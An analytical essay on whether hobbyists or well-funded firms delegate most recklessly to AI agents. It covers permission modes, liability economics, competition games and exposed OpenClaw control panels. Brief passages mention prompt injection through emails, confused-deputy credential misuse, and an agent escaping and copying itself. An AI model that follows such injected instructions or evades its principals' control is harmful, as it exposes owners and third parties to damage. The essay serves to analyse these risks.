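# Are small, poorly resourced users the most reckless in delegating to AI agents?

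## The claim and three ways to measure it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. It can delete a folder that a chatbot could only recommend deleting. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that grants its permissions. Principals differ greatly in how much they allow. Some confirm every step, while others let an agent work alone for hours on a computer that holds their passwords and email.

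A common reassurance is that the users who trust AI agents more are mostly hobbyists, who have too little money, reach and access to important systems to give an AI much power, even if they are completely careless. This sounds reasonable, and parts of it may be true. But it combines two claims, and evidence about who is careless is not evidence about how much they control.

### Agents, principals and permissions

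A permission is a kind of action an agent may take, with or without asking. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to tidy up an old project, which would involve deleting a folder of data files. The agent's permissions determine whether it may delete the folder and whether it has to ask first.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* (as of November 2026) describes several settings for this in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files or run commands, so the programmer sees the deletion coming and can refuse it. A mode for accepting edits lets the agent delete files inside the project folder without asking, and the programmer reviews the changes afterwards. In Auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions before they run, in place of the programmer, and by default it blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files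 older than the session. Bypass mode turns off nearly all permission prompts, so the agent deletes the folder without asking. Claude Code still asks before a few deletions in this mode, such as wiping the user's whole home directory, but a further setting removes that prompt too. Every mode except Manual is a form of auto-approval, meaning a setting under which an agent's actions go ahead without a person confirming each one.

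A principal can also grant permissions without choosing to. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command. By November, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default. A programmer who had never set a mode could install the update and find the agent doing more on its own.

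Permission modes determine only whether the agent asks before it acts. What a command can affect depends on other things, such as whether the agent works inside a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer) and which accounts are open on the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, points out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, so an assessment has to cover both what the system is allowed to do and what it can cause. Even small jobs raise this problem. An agent that writes tests for a new software feature needs access to documents and privileges in the code repository, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes, and separate permission systems usually govern the two.

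The word "principal" comes from law and economics. In 1976 the economists Jensen and Meckling used it for someone who contracts with another person, the agent, to do a job and make some of the decisions. They had shareholders and managers in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their account to AI. Whenever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's, the costs include what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the "residual loss" from decisions the principal would not have made. In the data folder case, the monitoring cost is the time the programmer spends reading prompts. The residual loss is a file that somebody still needed and that was not protected by the instruction to "tidy up". Wider permissions reduce monitoring but increase the residual loss, so every principal has to trade one against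 the other.

The analogy has limits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the economic theory and the law of agency both developed around human agents, and that the usual ways of controlling them may be harder to apply to software. The theory is still useful here because it treats giving an agent more freedom as a trade-off. A principal who turns off the prompts may be making a sensible decision or a terrible one, and the setting does not show which.

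### Where the argument comes from

Written out in full, the reassurance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI's capability (what it can do) is different from its power (what it can change in the world).
2. An AI's power comes from what people hand over to it.
3. The people who hand things over recklessly are mostly small users.
4. Small users have little to hand over.
5. So reckless delegation gives AI little power.

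The distinction between capability and power comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that power, rather than intelligence, is the property that matters for AI's effects on society. They describe a causal chain in which rising capabilities lead to increasingly powerful AI systems, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep rising indefinitely, so people could try to break only the other two links, from capability to power and from power to loss of control.

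Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who expect superintelligence have given up on keeping power from very capable systems, and so concentrate on alignment, which means making sure that powerful systems do not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead work on the link between capability and power. The commentator dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that one side assumes, more or less automatically, that more capable models are more powerful, while the other does not. Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, the security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. In a restatement of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI could not remove such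 limits by improving its own design.

They separate capability from power. The idea that power comes from what people hand over is close to their view, but stronger than their argument needs. They say that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, and they call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. This describes how organisations hand over power, but leaves open whether an AI could get power some other way.

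They do not assert the remaining premises, that reckless principals are small and that small principals have little to give. In their account of AI's risks, they never identify careless deployers as small or poor. Their reasons why their optimism about accidents might fail involve both large and small deployers. A company might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, as when an agent that controls almost every consumer device causes a catastrophic loss of data. Or a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. They classify that possibility as misalignment and consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Still, in that case the principal's own means would not limit the damage, and the reassurance depends on such a limit.

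Narayanan and Kapoor base their own calm on how institutions behave and, for firms, on the commercial cost of badly controlled AI. The restatement uses doctors as an example. Surveys find that most doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect them to start "YOLOing it" and delegating their decisions to ChatGPT, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation stand in the way. Hobbyists have no licence or regulator to worry about, so anyone extending the argument to them needs a different reason not to worry. The obvious candidate is that hobbyists have nothing to hand over.

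The distinction between intelligence and power is itself disputed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that intelligence is not sufficient for power but argues that it is necessary and that the two have always gone together. It says that powerful people who cannot raise their own intelligence hire clever people, and that an AI can hire both people and other AIs. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues for keeping the two separate because, if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

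The point about hiring somewhat weakens the reassurance, even if the distinction holds. If an agent can use a small budget to make more money or hire people, the resources a hobbyist gives it are only its starting point. The less an agent can add to those resources, the safer it is to judge the danger by the principal's means.

### What makes delegation reckless

Reckless delegation means giving an agent more freedom to act than the possible damage and the safeguards justify. A permission setting shows how much freedom the agent has, but nothing about the possible damage and little about the safeguards.

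By this definition, using bypass mode on an empty test machine is not reckless. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as virtual machines without internet access, and says the switch that removes the last deletion prompt belongs in one "whose contents you can afford to lose". A programmer who follows that advice gives the agent complete freedom where it can't damage anything important. Running the same agent in the same mode on a laptop with an open connection to a company's live customer database is reckless, even though a record of the permission setting would look identical.

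Tying an agent's freedom to the stakes is a fairly common idea in the literature on AI governance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for permissions that adapt to risk in fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, with continuous checks and automatic withdrawal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from least privilege, the minimum permission a task requires, and recommends weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of human oversight. Judging by stakes and judging by least privilege can give different results. An agent on the empty test machine may well have more permissions than its task needs, which breaks the rule of least privilege, although little could go wrong. Proportion to the stakes seems the better test of recklessness, but least privilege is the better habit for people who cannot easily estimate the damage in advance, which is probably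 most people.

Approval prompts don't prove that a user is careful, either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a rule requiring human approval of every action will usually either lead people to approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns that routine approval without real scrutiny offers limited protection. A firm whose staff click "yes" two hundred times a day without reading may be no more careful than a hobbyist who turned the prompts off, yet a survey that asked whether a human approves the agent's actions would count the firm as careful.

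The definition also makes the premise harder to support, because people with less at stake are less likely to qualify as reckless. If a hobbyist's agent can reach only a toy project with a backup, letting it act freely is in proportion to the possible damage, and the hobbyist is not reckless. A count of everyone who uses bypass mode will therefore overstate the number of reckless hobbyists, plausibly by more than it overstates the number of reckless firms. The hobbyists who do qualify are those with something to lose, such as family photographs with no second copy or a mail account that could be used to reset all their other passwords.

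### Resources, and four kinds of principal

"Poorly resourced" also needs to be defined. A principal's resources are the money, staff, and access to systems and data that it can use to support an agent.

Money is the most direct link between resources and power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts it as a form of power because its owner can use it to pursue many different goals, and he says the same of control over general-purpose technologies such as computing. Staff are more ambiguous, because a principal with more people has more of them to set up agents but also more to review what the agents do and notice problems. Access connects an agent to things that other people depend on, and it makes the agent worth attacking whether or not its owner is rich. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing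 its valid credentials.

Four kinds of principal combine these resources differently:

- A hobbyist uses an agent for personal projects, with personal money and no staff.
- A small business has customers and keeps records about them, but usually employs nobody whose whole job is security.
- A venture-funded startup may have ten employees and several million dollars from investors, and its product may run inside the systems of much larger customers.
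- A large firm has money, staff and access in quantity, and often a department that decides which software employees may use.

The startup has few staff but plenty of money, and its access may be out of proportion to either, so anybody who says that reckless users are "small" has to say in what respect. A hobbyist who volunteers to maintain a free software library may have almost no money, but if thousands of companies install that library, one bad release could harm them all. When a bank employee runs an agent on a work laptop to do the bank's business, the employee chooses the settings, but the bank is the principal because the agent works for it and has its access. This is true whether or not the bank's managers know about the agent.

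### The three measures

"Small users are the most reckless" could be a claim about any of three quantities.

The reckless rate is the share of a group that delegates recklessly. Comparing the rates of different groups shows whether a typical hobbyist is less careful than a typical firm.

The head-count share is the fraction of all reckless principals that belong to a given group. It depends on both the group's rate of recklessness and its size, so a very large group can account for most reckless principals even if its members are fairly careful.

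The exposure share is a group's part of all the value that reckless principals put within an agent's reach. For each group, the exposed value is the number of principals × the reckless share × the average value within the agent's reach. (The average has to be the one for the group's reckless members. If careless firms tend to be the ones with less to lose, an average over all firms would be too high.)

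An invented example shows how far apart these can be. None of the numbers in it comes from data.

| | Hobbyists | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principals | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Reckless rate | 40% | 10% |
| Reckless principals | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| Head-count share | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Value within the agent's reach, each | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Exposed value | $400 million | $1 billion |
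| Exposure share | 29% | 71% |

The hobbyists here are four times as likely to be reckless as the firms, and reckless hobbyists outnumber reckless firms 400 to 1. Someone who said "it's mostly hobbyists" would be right by head count. But that isn't reassuring, because each reckless firm exposes 1,000 times as much as each reckless hobbyist, so the firms expose 2.5 times as much in total (1,000 ÷ 400).

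Even if every hobbyist were reckless, their exposed value would rise only to $1 billion, the same as the firms'. For the firms to match the hobbyists' present total, their reckless rate would have to fall from 10% to 4%. Raising the guess about value by the same factor of 2.5, from $1,000 to $2,500 per hobbyist, would also make the two groups equal, and any higher value would put the hobbyists' total above the firms'. A reckless rate can't exceed 100%, but the value within an agent's reach has no such limit. The example therefore shows that a group can account for a small share of reckless users and a large share of exposed value, but not which group has more exposed value in reality.

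Exposure may also be spread unevenly among firms. If the thousand reckless firms expose an average of a million dollars each, one of them could account for $500 million and the other 999 for about half a million apiece. A survey of a few hundred firms would very likely miss the one with the largest exposure. Hobbyists' stakes presumably vary less, so a survey of the same size would describe them better.

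Expected loss is exposed value multiplied by the chance that something goes wrong and by the fraction of the value that would then be lost. The number of users matters more when their failures are linked. If 400,000 hobbyists each made a separate mistake, the result would be 400,000 small accidents, most of them of no concern to anyone else. But a single flaw in an agent they all use could harm them all at once.

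The usual kinds of evidence only partly capture these measures. Usage logs, which record what users did with a product, can show how often people turn on auto-approval, but seldom what the agent could have destroyed. Surveys can cover size and safeguards, but researchers have to take the answers on trust. Survey results also depend on how firms are counted. Some figures are employment-weighted, meaning that each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers. If nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses agents, the adoption rate is 10% when every firm counts equally and 91% when the figure is employment-weighted.

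## The case that hobbyists and very small firms are the least careful

There are good reasons to expect small principals to have the highest reckless rate. A hobbyist who wants an agent to read and answer email can simply allow it. An employee of a large firm who wants the same thing may need approval from a manager and the IT department, and an auditor may ask about it a year later. Nobody checks what the hobbyist does, and a shop with five employees often has little more oversight.

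Precautions also cost small users more per person. Suppose it takes $5,000 of an expert's time to build a sandbox in which an agent can work safely. A firm that copies it to 1,000 employees would spend $5 on each, while a hobbyist would spend the full $5,000 to protect one laptop. Even a hobbyist who worried about security as much as the firm would therefore sensibly buy less of it.

Small users may also take less care because they have little to lose. Economists made this argument about accidents in general decades ago.

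### The judgment-proof problem

A person is "judgment proof" if they can't pay everything a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how this affects the care that people take. In the model, a person takes care at a cost of x. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h to other people. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

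x + p(x) · h

A person with assets w can't pay more than w, however much harm they do. If the law makes them pay for any accident they cause, and they care only about their average outcome, they choose the care that minimises

x + p(x) · min(w, h)

where min(w, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. When w is at least as large as h, the two formulas are the same, and self-interest leads to the right amount of care. When w is smaller, the person ignores any harm beyond w.

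Suppose a hobbyist keeps a sports club's accounts with the help of an agent, which could do $200,000 of harm by leaking the members' bank details. A $500 precaution, such as a weekend spent restricting the agent's access, would cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. That would reduce expected liability by $8,000 (4% of $200,000) for someone who could pay in full, but by only $80 (4% of $2,000) for someone with $2,000. The break-even point is $12,500 in assets (500 ÷ 0.04), so anyone with less has no financial reason to take the precaution.

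Shavell proves that, under this rule, people with very few assets take no care, and that above some point care rises with assets. People with few assets also take up risky activities they should avoid. Even with care, the club's agent does $2,000 of expected harm (1% of $200,000). If it benefits its owner by only $300, nobody should run it. But an owner who has $2,000 and takes no care expects to pay only $100 (5% of $2,000), so they run it anyway.

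A negligence rule can reduce the problem, because people pay only if they took less than proper care. The weekend's work would then remove the owner's liability altogether instead of making it less likely. Shavell shows that this leads more people to take proper care, though not the poorest. In the example, the break-even point falls from $12,500 to $10,000 (500 ÷ 0.05), which makes no difference to someone with $2,000.

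Insurance could make owners pay for the expected harm through their premiums, but owners with few assets, who most need it, have the least reason to buy it. For the owner with $2,000, 99% of a $200,000 policy would cover harm they would never have to pay for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out people with few assets, and that they weaken the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe how careful customers are. Insurers would probably find this hard to observe with agents, because a customer can change a permission setting in a second.

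In the model, however, carelessness depends on assets relative to potential harm, not on size itself. A startup with $1 million whose agent could do $50 million of harm could pay for only 2% of the damage, close to the hobbyist's 1%. With the same probabilities, care saves the startup 4% of $1 million, or $40,000, so it will skip care that costs $100,000. That care would prevent $2 million of expected harm, 250 times as much as the hobbyist's weekend of care would. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

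The model also covers only harm to others, whereas hobbyists bear the full loss when an agent damages their own files. If an agent could destroy work that would take its owner 1,000 hours to redo, and the owner values an hour at $15, the same care would save 4% of $15,000, or $600, so it would be worth $500 even to someone with almost nothing in the bank. A hobbyist who gives an agent unrestricted access to an irreplaceable archive without backing it up has probably misjudged the risk or never thought about it.

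According to the judgment-proof argument, hobbyists will be careless because their agents could do other people far more harm than the hobbyists can pay for. This is in tension with the reassurance that hobbyists' agents can't do much harm. Both can be true for some amounts of harm, since $200,000 is a hundred times what the club's bookkeeper owns but still a small sum for a country. But the more harm a hobbyist's agent can do to strangers, the better the judgment-proof argument explains the carelessness and the weaker the reassurance becomes.

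Some owners may also escape liability because nobody can identify them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this from being unable to pay. If victims could trace only one accident in four to its source, the saving for someone who can pay in full would drop from $8,000 to $2,000. Rich owners would then have less incentive to be careful too, though a firm with a known name and signed contracts is presumably easier to find than a stranger with a rented server.

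### Commercial and regulatory pressure

Firms have reasons for care besides lawsuits. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Where companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, they expect a race to the bottom, as happened among American steamboat operators and meatpackers. They say such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves.

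Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. They believe that safety helped cause these commercial results. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) still describes Waymo as the US market leader, so the example has held up so far.

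Four companies are a small sample, and the example supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Uber and Cruise had plenty of money and were still careless. They faced consequences only after they had put cars on public roads. If the market and regulators take years to remove careless firms, the fact that they eventually do is little evidence of how careful firms are when a technology is new.

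The pressure also depends on people being able to see who was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and where they think market forces arguably fell short. Agents could resemble either. Customers can easily blame a company whose agent wipes their database, but they might never trace a theft back to an agent that leaked a password six months earlier.

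Hobbyists face none of this pressure, but very small firms do feel it. A dentist with two employees has a licence and a local reputation to lose, and a leak of patient records that a hospital chain would survive could close the practice. If this argument is right, private users should be much less careful than businesses, but it is less clear that small businesses should be less careful than large ones.

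### OpenClaw and its open control panels

The best-known case of private users granting an agent broad access is OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that spread in early 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it as a hobby project called Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. A user installs it on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server, connects it to an AI model, and messages it on WhatsApp or Telegram. Steinberger said the project drew 2 million visitors in one week.

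The agent needs access to be useful. It can browse the web, shop, read and write files and send email, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Balilti's *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (2026), an analysis from the company Token Security, adds that the agent can run commands and scripts and stores login credentials in unencrypted files. Unless the user sets up a sandbox, the agent can reach everything the user can. Some users gave it root access, meaning complete control of the computer, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*.

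Steinberger warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installer displays its own warnings. But Cruz, in the security company Bitsight's study *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, thinks that most users clicked through the set-up without fully understanding it. In Shavell's explanation, by contrast, careless people know what they are doing.

The most visible mistake was to put OpenClaw's control panel on the open internet. The panel is a web page from which the owner instructs the agent and changes its settings, and a stranger who gets in can use everything connected to it. Cruz describes how this happens:

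1. A user who wants to reach the agent from anywhere rents a server and tells OpenClaw to accept outside connections.
2. An error message appears. It recommends a private network, but it also names a setting that gets around the problem.
3. The user changes the setting. OpenClaw then asks for a password or token, but accepts one as short as "a".

Other users put a second program in front of the panel that made every visitor appear local, which could leave the panel open without a password. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy panel and saw the first probes within minutes.

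How much of this was the users' fault depends partly on the default setting. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenClaw opened its panel to all networks by default. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report on research by the internet-scanning company Censys, says the panel by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, attributes the exposure to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and users' explicit choices. If Censys is right, many owners of open panels took a deliberate step to open them, although some may not have understood what they were doing.

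Several companies scanned the internet for open panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's count. A few days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much higher count from the same company.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Reported by |
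|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | more than 30,000 | Cruz |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12 February | more than 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| Late March | about 500,000 or more | ASTELD, second-hand |

The counts measure somewhat different things. Cruz counted all the installations that appeared over 13 days, including any that had gone by the end, while Censys gave a total for one date. But the number clearly grew fast, rising from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week by Censys's count.

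The share of these installations that an attacker could have taken over is less certain, but about a third seems the better estimate. SiliconANGLE reported that 63% were open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine, but its count of 12,812 such installations is only 32% of the 40,214 installations. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. Censys found that most of the panels it saw still required a token.

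An open panel does not prove that its owner was reckless, because the scans can't show which accounts the agent could use. A rented server with no accounts connected and nothing on it is little different from an empty test machine. The scans also miss agents with closed panels, even those with root access to a laptop full of private documents. Settings files, which the security company UpGuard has studied, record permissions more directly. Nobody knows how many people used OpenClaw in total, so the number of exposed installations can't be converted into a share of users who were reckless.

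Users' reports are consistent with widespread access problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analyses 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues filed on GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code, and sorts 521 reported weaknesses by type. Access problems, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, were the largest group, at 35%. Injection attacks, which include hiding instructions for the agent in an email or web page, made up 17%. People who post about security problems are probably more attentive than the average user, so these figures show which problems people noticed, not how common they were.

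### Private individuals and company staff

Cruz offers the best evidence on who ran the exposed installations, because Bitsight maps internet addresses to the organisations they belong to. The technology sector had the most installations, but it includes hosting companies, which rent small servers to anyone for $5. Censys found at least 30% of the installations on one provider, Alibaba Cloud, though it warned that its scans probably exaggerated the concentration. We would expect this pattern if most of the owners were hobbyists, but it would look the same if they were engineers at startups, because the addresses belong to the hosting companies and not to their customers. Cruz also found installations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, and took this as a sign that OpenClaw might already be running inside corporate networks.

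*Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 29 January that Token Security had found employees using OpenClaw at 22% of its customers in less than a week of analysis. A company counted if it had even one user, which makes large companies look worse. If one worker in 1,000 used OpenClaw, a firm of 10 people would have a 1% chance of having a user, and a firm of 1,000 would have a 63% chance. Token Security also sells tools for finding such agents, and its customers are not a random sample of firms.

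Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 17% had used OpenClaw. (A chart in the same article, covering tools used for work, gives 19%.) The survey also found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems. The published results don't show whether the OpenClaw users were among the cautious ones. But because many professionals had used OpenClaw, its popularity alone isn't evidence about hobbyists.

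A firm could not rely on its expertise to make the agent safe, either. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos recommends running it only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data, and expects that even organisations with deep AI and security experience would struggle to configure it well. Companies have still had to deal with it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions at the end of August. In November, Perry (2026) was still treating the agent as a problem for companies in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

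An employee who runs a private agent can give it access to a firm's data while taking only a hobbyist's precautions. Balilti imagines a worker who installs the agent on a personal laptop, connects it to the company's Slack and asks it over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches confidential documents and sends back a summary through a consumer app, without the security department seeing any of it. If the documents leak, the worker probably can't pay for the damage, so their incentives are much like those of the hobbyist with $2,000. One remedy Shavell discusses is making employers liable for harm their employees cause, which gives someone who can pay a reason to supervise. But this reduces risk only as far as the employer can control what the employee does, and OpenClaw keeps no central log that would show the company what the agent has read or where it has sent the information.

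## The case that competition leads well-funded firms to delegate more

The competition argument is about employers who order their staff to use agents, unlike the employer in Balilti's example, whose worker uses one secretly. Checking an agent's work takes time, so a firm that checks less can release products sooner, and its rivals may feel they have to do the same. If firms behave like this, many of the least careful principals are well-funded companies with customers and valuable data, and the premise that reckless users are mostly small is wrong.

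Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between militaries will produce AI agents that take over human roles and gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about AI, but they partly agree, since they think strict approval rules may lose out to less safe arrangements.

Some people at the AI companies seem to see their position this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI developers have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their request is about how fast companies develop AI, not the permissions they give to agents. But the employees would have less need to ask for the government's help if they thought their own company could safely slow down alone.

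### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell competing accounting software. Each can have its engineers check what its agents do (careful) or let the agents work unchecked (fast). The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's profit first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

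If firm B is careful, firm A earns 7 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If firm B goes fast, firm A earns 3 by going fast and 2 by being careful. So firm A does better by going fast whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms go fast and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had been careful.

Many OpenClaw users probably didn't understand what they were agreeing to, but the managers of the two firms in this game could be diligent, understand the risks perfectly, and still go fast. Better training or clearer warnings would not change their decision.

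Real firms compete for years, and this can make care worthwhile. Suppose each firm stays careful until it sees the other go fast, and then goes fast from then on. The first firm to go fast gains 2 that year (7 instead of 5) but loses 2 in every later year (3 instead of 5). Going fast first is therefore worthwhile only if the firm expects, on average, less than one more year of competition. But this works only if each firm can see how closely the other supervises its agents, and outsiders can't normally see a company's permission settings.

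The game also assumes that oversight slows a firm down, but some safeguards hardly do. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a July 2026 essay on delegation, Spinellis recommends tests, access restrictions, spending limits and easily reversible actions, along with slower measures such as review gates. An agent in a well-built sandbox can work as fast as an unrestricted one on most jobs. A firm that can afford to build such a sandbox may not have to choose between care and speed, at least for work that doesn't touch live systems.

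### Who pays for accidents

The profits in the table leave out accidents. Suppose going fast adds an expected accident cost of $3 million a year, and the fast firm pays all of it. Going fast now earns $4 million against a careful rival (7 − 3), less than the $5 million from being careful. Against a fast rival it earns nothing (3 − 3), less than the $2 million from being careful. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even though the firms compete as hard as before.

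Accident costs often fall partly on customers or strangers, so the result depends on how much of the $3 million the fast firm has to pay.

| Share the fast firm pays | Profit from going fast against a careful rival (being careful earns 5) | Profit from going fast against a fast rival (being careful earns 2) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | Both go fast |
| Half | 5.5 | 1.5 | One goes fast, the other stays careful |
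| All | 4 | 0 | Both stay careful |

When a fast firm pays half the cost, going fast is worthwhile only if its rival is careful. One firm then goes fast, and the other stays careful and accepts lower profits because going fast too would earn it even less. Competition therefore doesn't always make every firm go fast. With these numbers, both go fast if the fast firm pays less than a third of the cost, and both are careful if it pays more than two thirds.

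The share of the loss that a firm bears will differ between kinds of accident. If an agent wipes a company's own code, the company bears nearly all of the loss, but if it leaks customers' passwords and nobody traces the theft, the customers bear most of it. We should therefore expect competing firms to guard against accidents that mainly hurt themselves and neglect those that mainly hurt others. The races to the bottom among steamboat operators and meatpackers also depended on other people bearing most of the loss.

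The game doesn't require the firms to be rich, so it applies to two corner shops as well as to two banks. It gives a reason to expect more pressure to delegate on businesses than on hobbyists, who usually have no rival to beat, but it does not by itself show that well-funded firms are more reckless than small ones.

### Investors' money and distant managers

Venture funding may be one such addition. A startup typically has money for a limited period and must show results before it can raise more. In the repeated game, a firm that may have closed by next year has little reason to protect an arrangement in which it and its rivals are all careful.

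A startup's investors may also want it to take larger risks than its founder does. Suppose a careful plan is certain to make the startup worth $20 million, while a fast plan has a 10% chance of making it worth $300 million and a 90% chance of leaving it worthless. The fast plan is worth $30 million on average. A fund that owns 50 such startups can expect about five large successes and a total of $1.5 billion if they all choose the fast plan, compared with $1 billion if they are all careful. The founder of a single startup would have a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, and might well prefer the $20 million.

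So far this is ordinary business risk. Now suppose the fast plan also carries a one-in-five chance that the startup's agents do $100 million of harm to customers, and that this happens only when the startup would have failed anyway. The expected harm is $20 million, so the fast plan is now worth $10 million to everyone combined, half as much as the careful one. The investors still prefer the fast plan because limited liability means they can lose only the money they put in, which they would already have lost in those cases. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the agent now has much more money behind it.

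Customers may push firms to delegate less. A startup that sells to banks needs them to trust it with their data, and one widely reported accident could end the company. Whether this outweighs the investors' pressure probably depends on how much customers ask about agents before they buy.

A firm's size may also make it less careful. In a large firm, the executive who orders staff to use agents never sees a permission prompt. If an engineer gets 150 prompts a day and spends 12 seconds on each, they take up half an hour, or about 6% of an eight-hour day. If the firm measures the engineer's output but not how well they judge the prompts, turning the prompts off raises the engineer's measured output, while the security department may have to deal with any later accident. A hobbyist who turns off the prompts owns the files that the agent might delete, and so bears the risk personally.

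Large organisations lost track of what they had delegated long before AI agents existed. Spinellis describes how Barings, a 230-year-old bank, collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office meant to process and check the trades. Reporting lines were unclear, so nobody was plainly responsible for supervising him, and he hid losses until they destroyed the bank. The inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the activity, separate the duties or act on warnings. Barings had money, staff and a reputation to protect, but nobody looked closely enough.

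Spinellis calls delegation to agents "neither inherently wise nor inherently reckless" and says that managers who delegate a task remain accountable for it. He thinks poor supervision matters more with agents, because an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one.

### Firms that order, measure and reward AI use

Plenty of evidence shows that firms push their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

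Google, one of the world's richest companies, seems to have acted from fear of falling behind, if two published accounts are right. Tokenfeed's *Google forms elite team to catch up*, a second-hand account, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin wrote a memo about urgently closing a gap in its agents' abilities. He also required every engineer working on Gemini, Google's AI model, to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. The newsletter Turing Post describes Google's leaders as wanting to beat Anthropic at agents for businesses. It reports that they moved the Nobel laureate John Jumper onto a coding team, and that he left for Anthropic within months.

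However, a firm can require employees to use agents and still have them check the agents' work. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. The 92 "AI high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and with significant value, were more likely than the other 1,429 to report that employees' use of AI is a factor in managing their performance.

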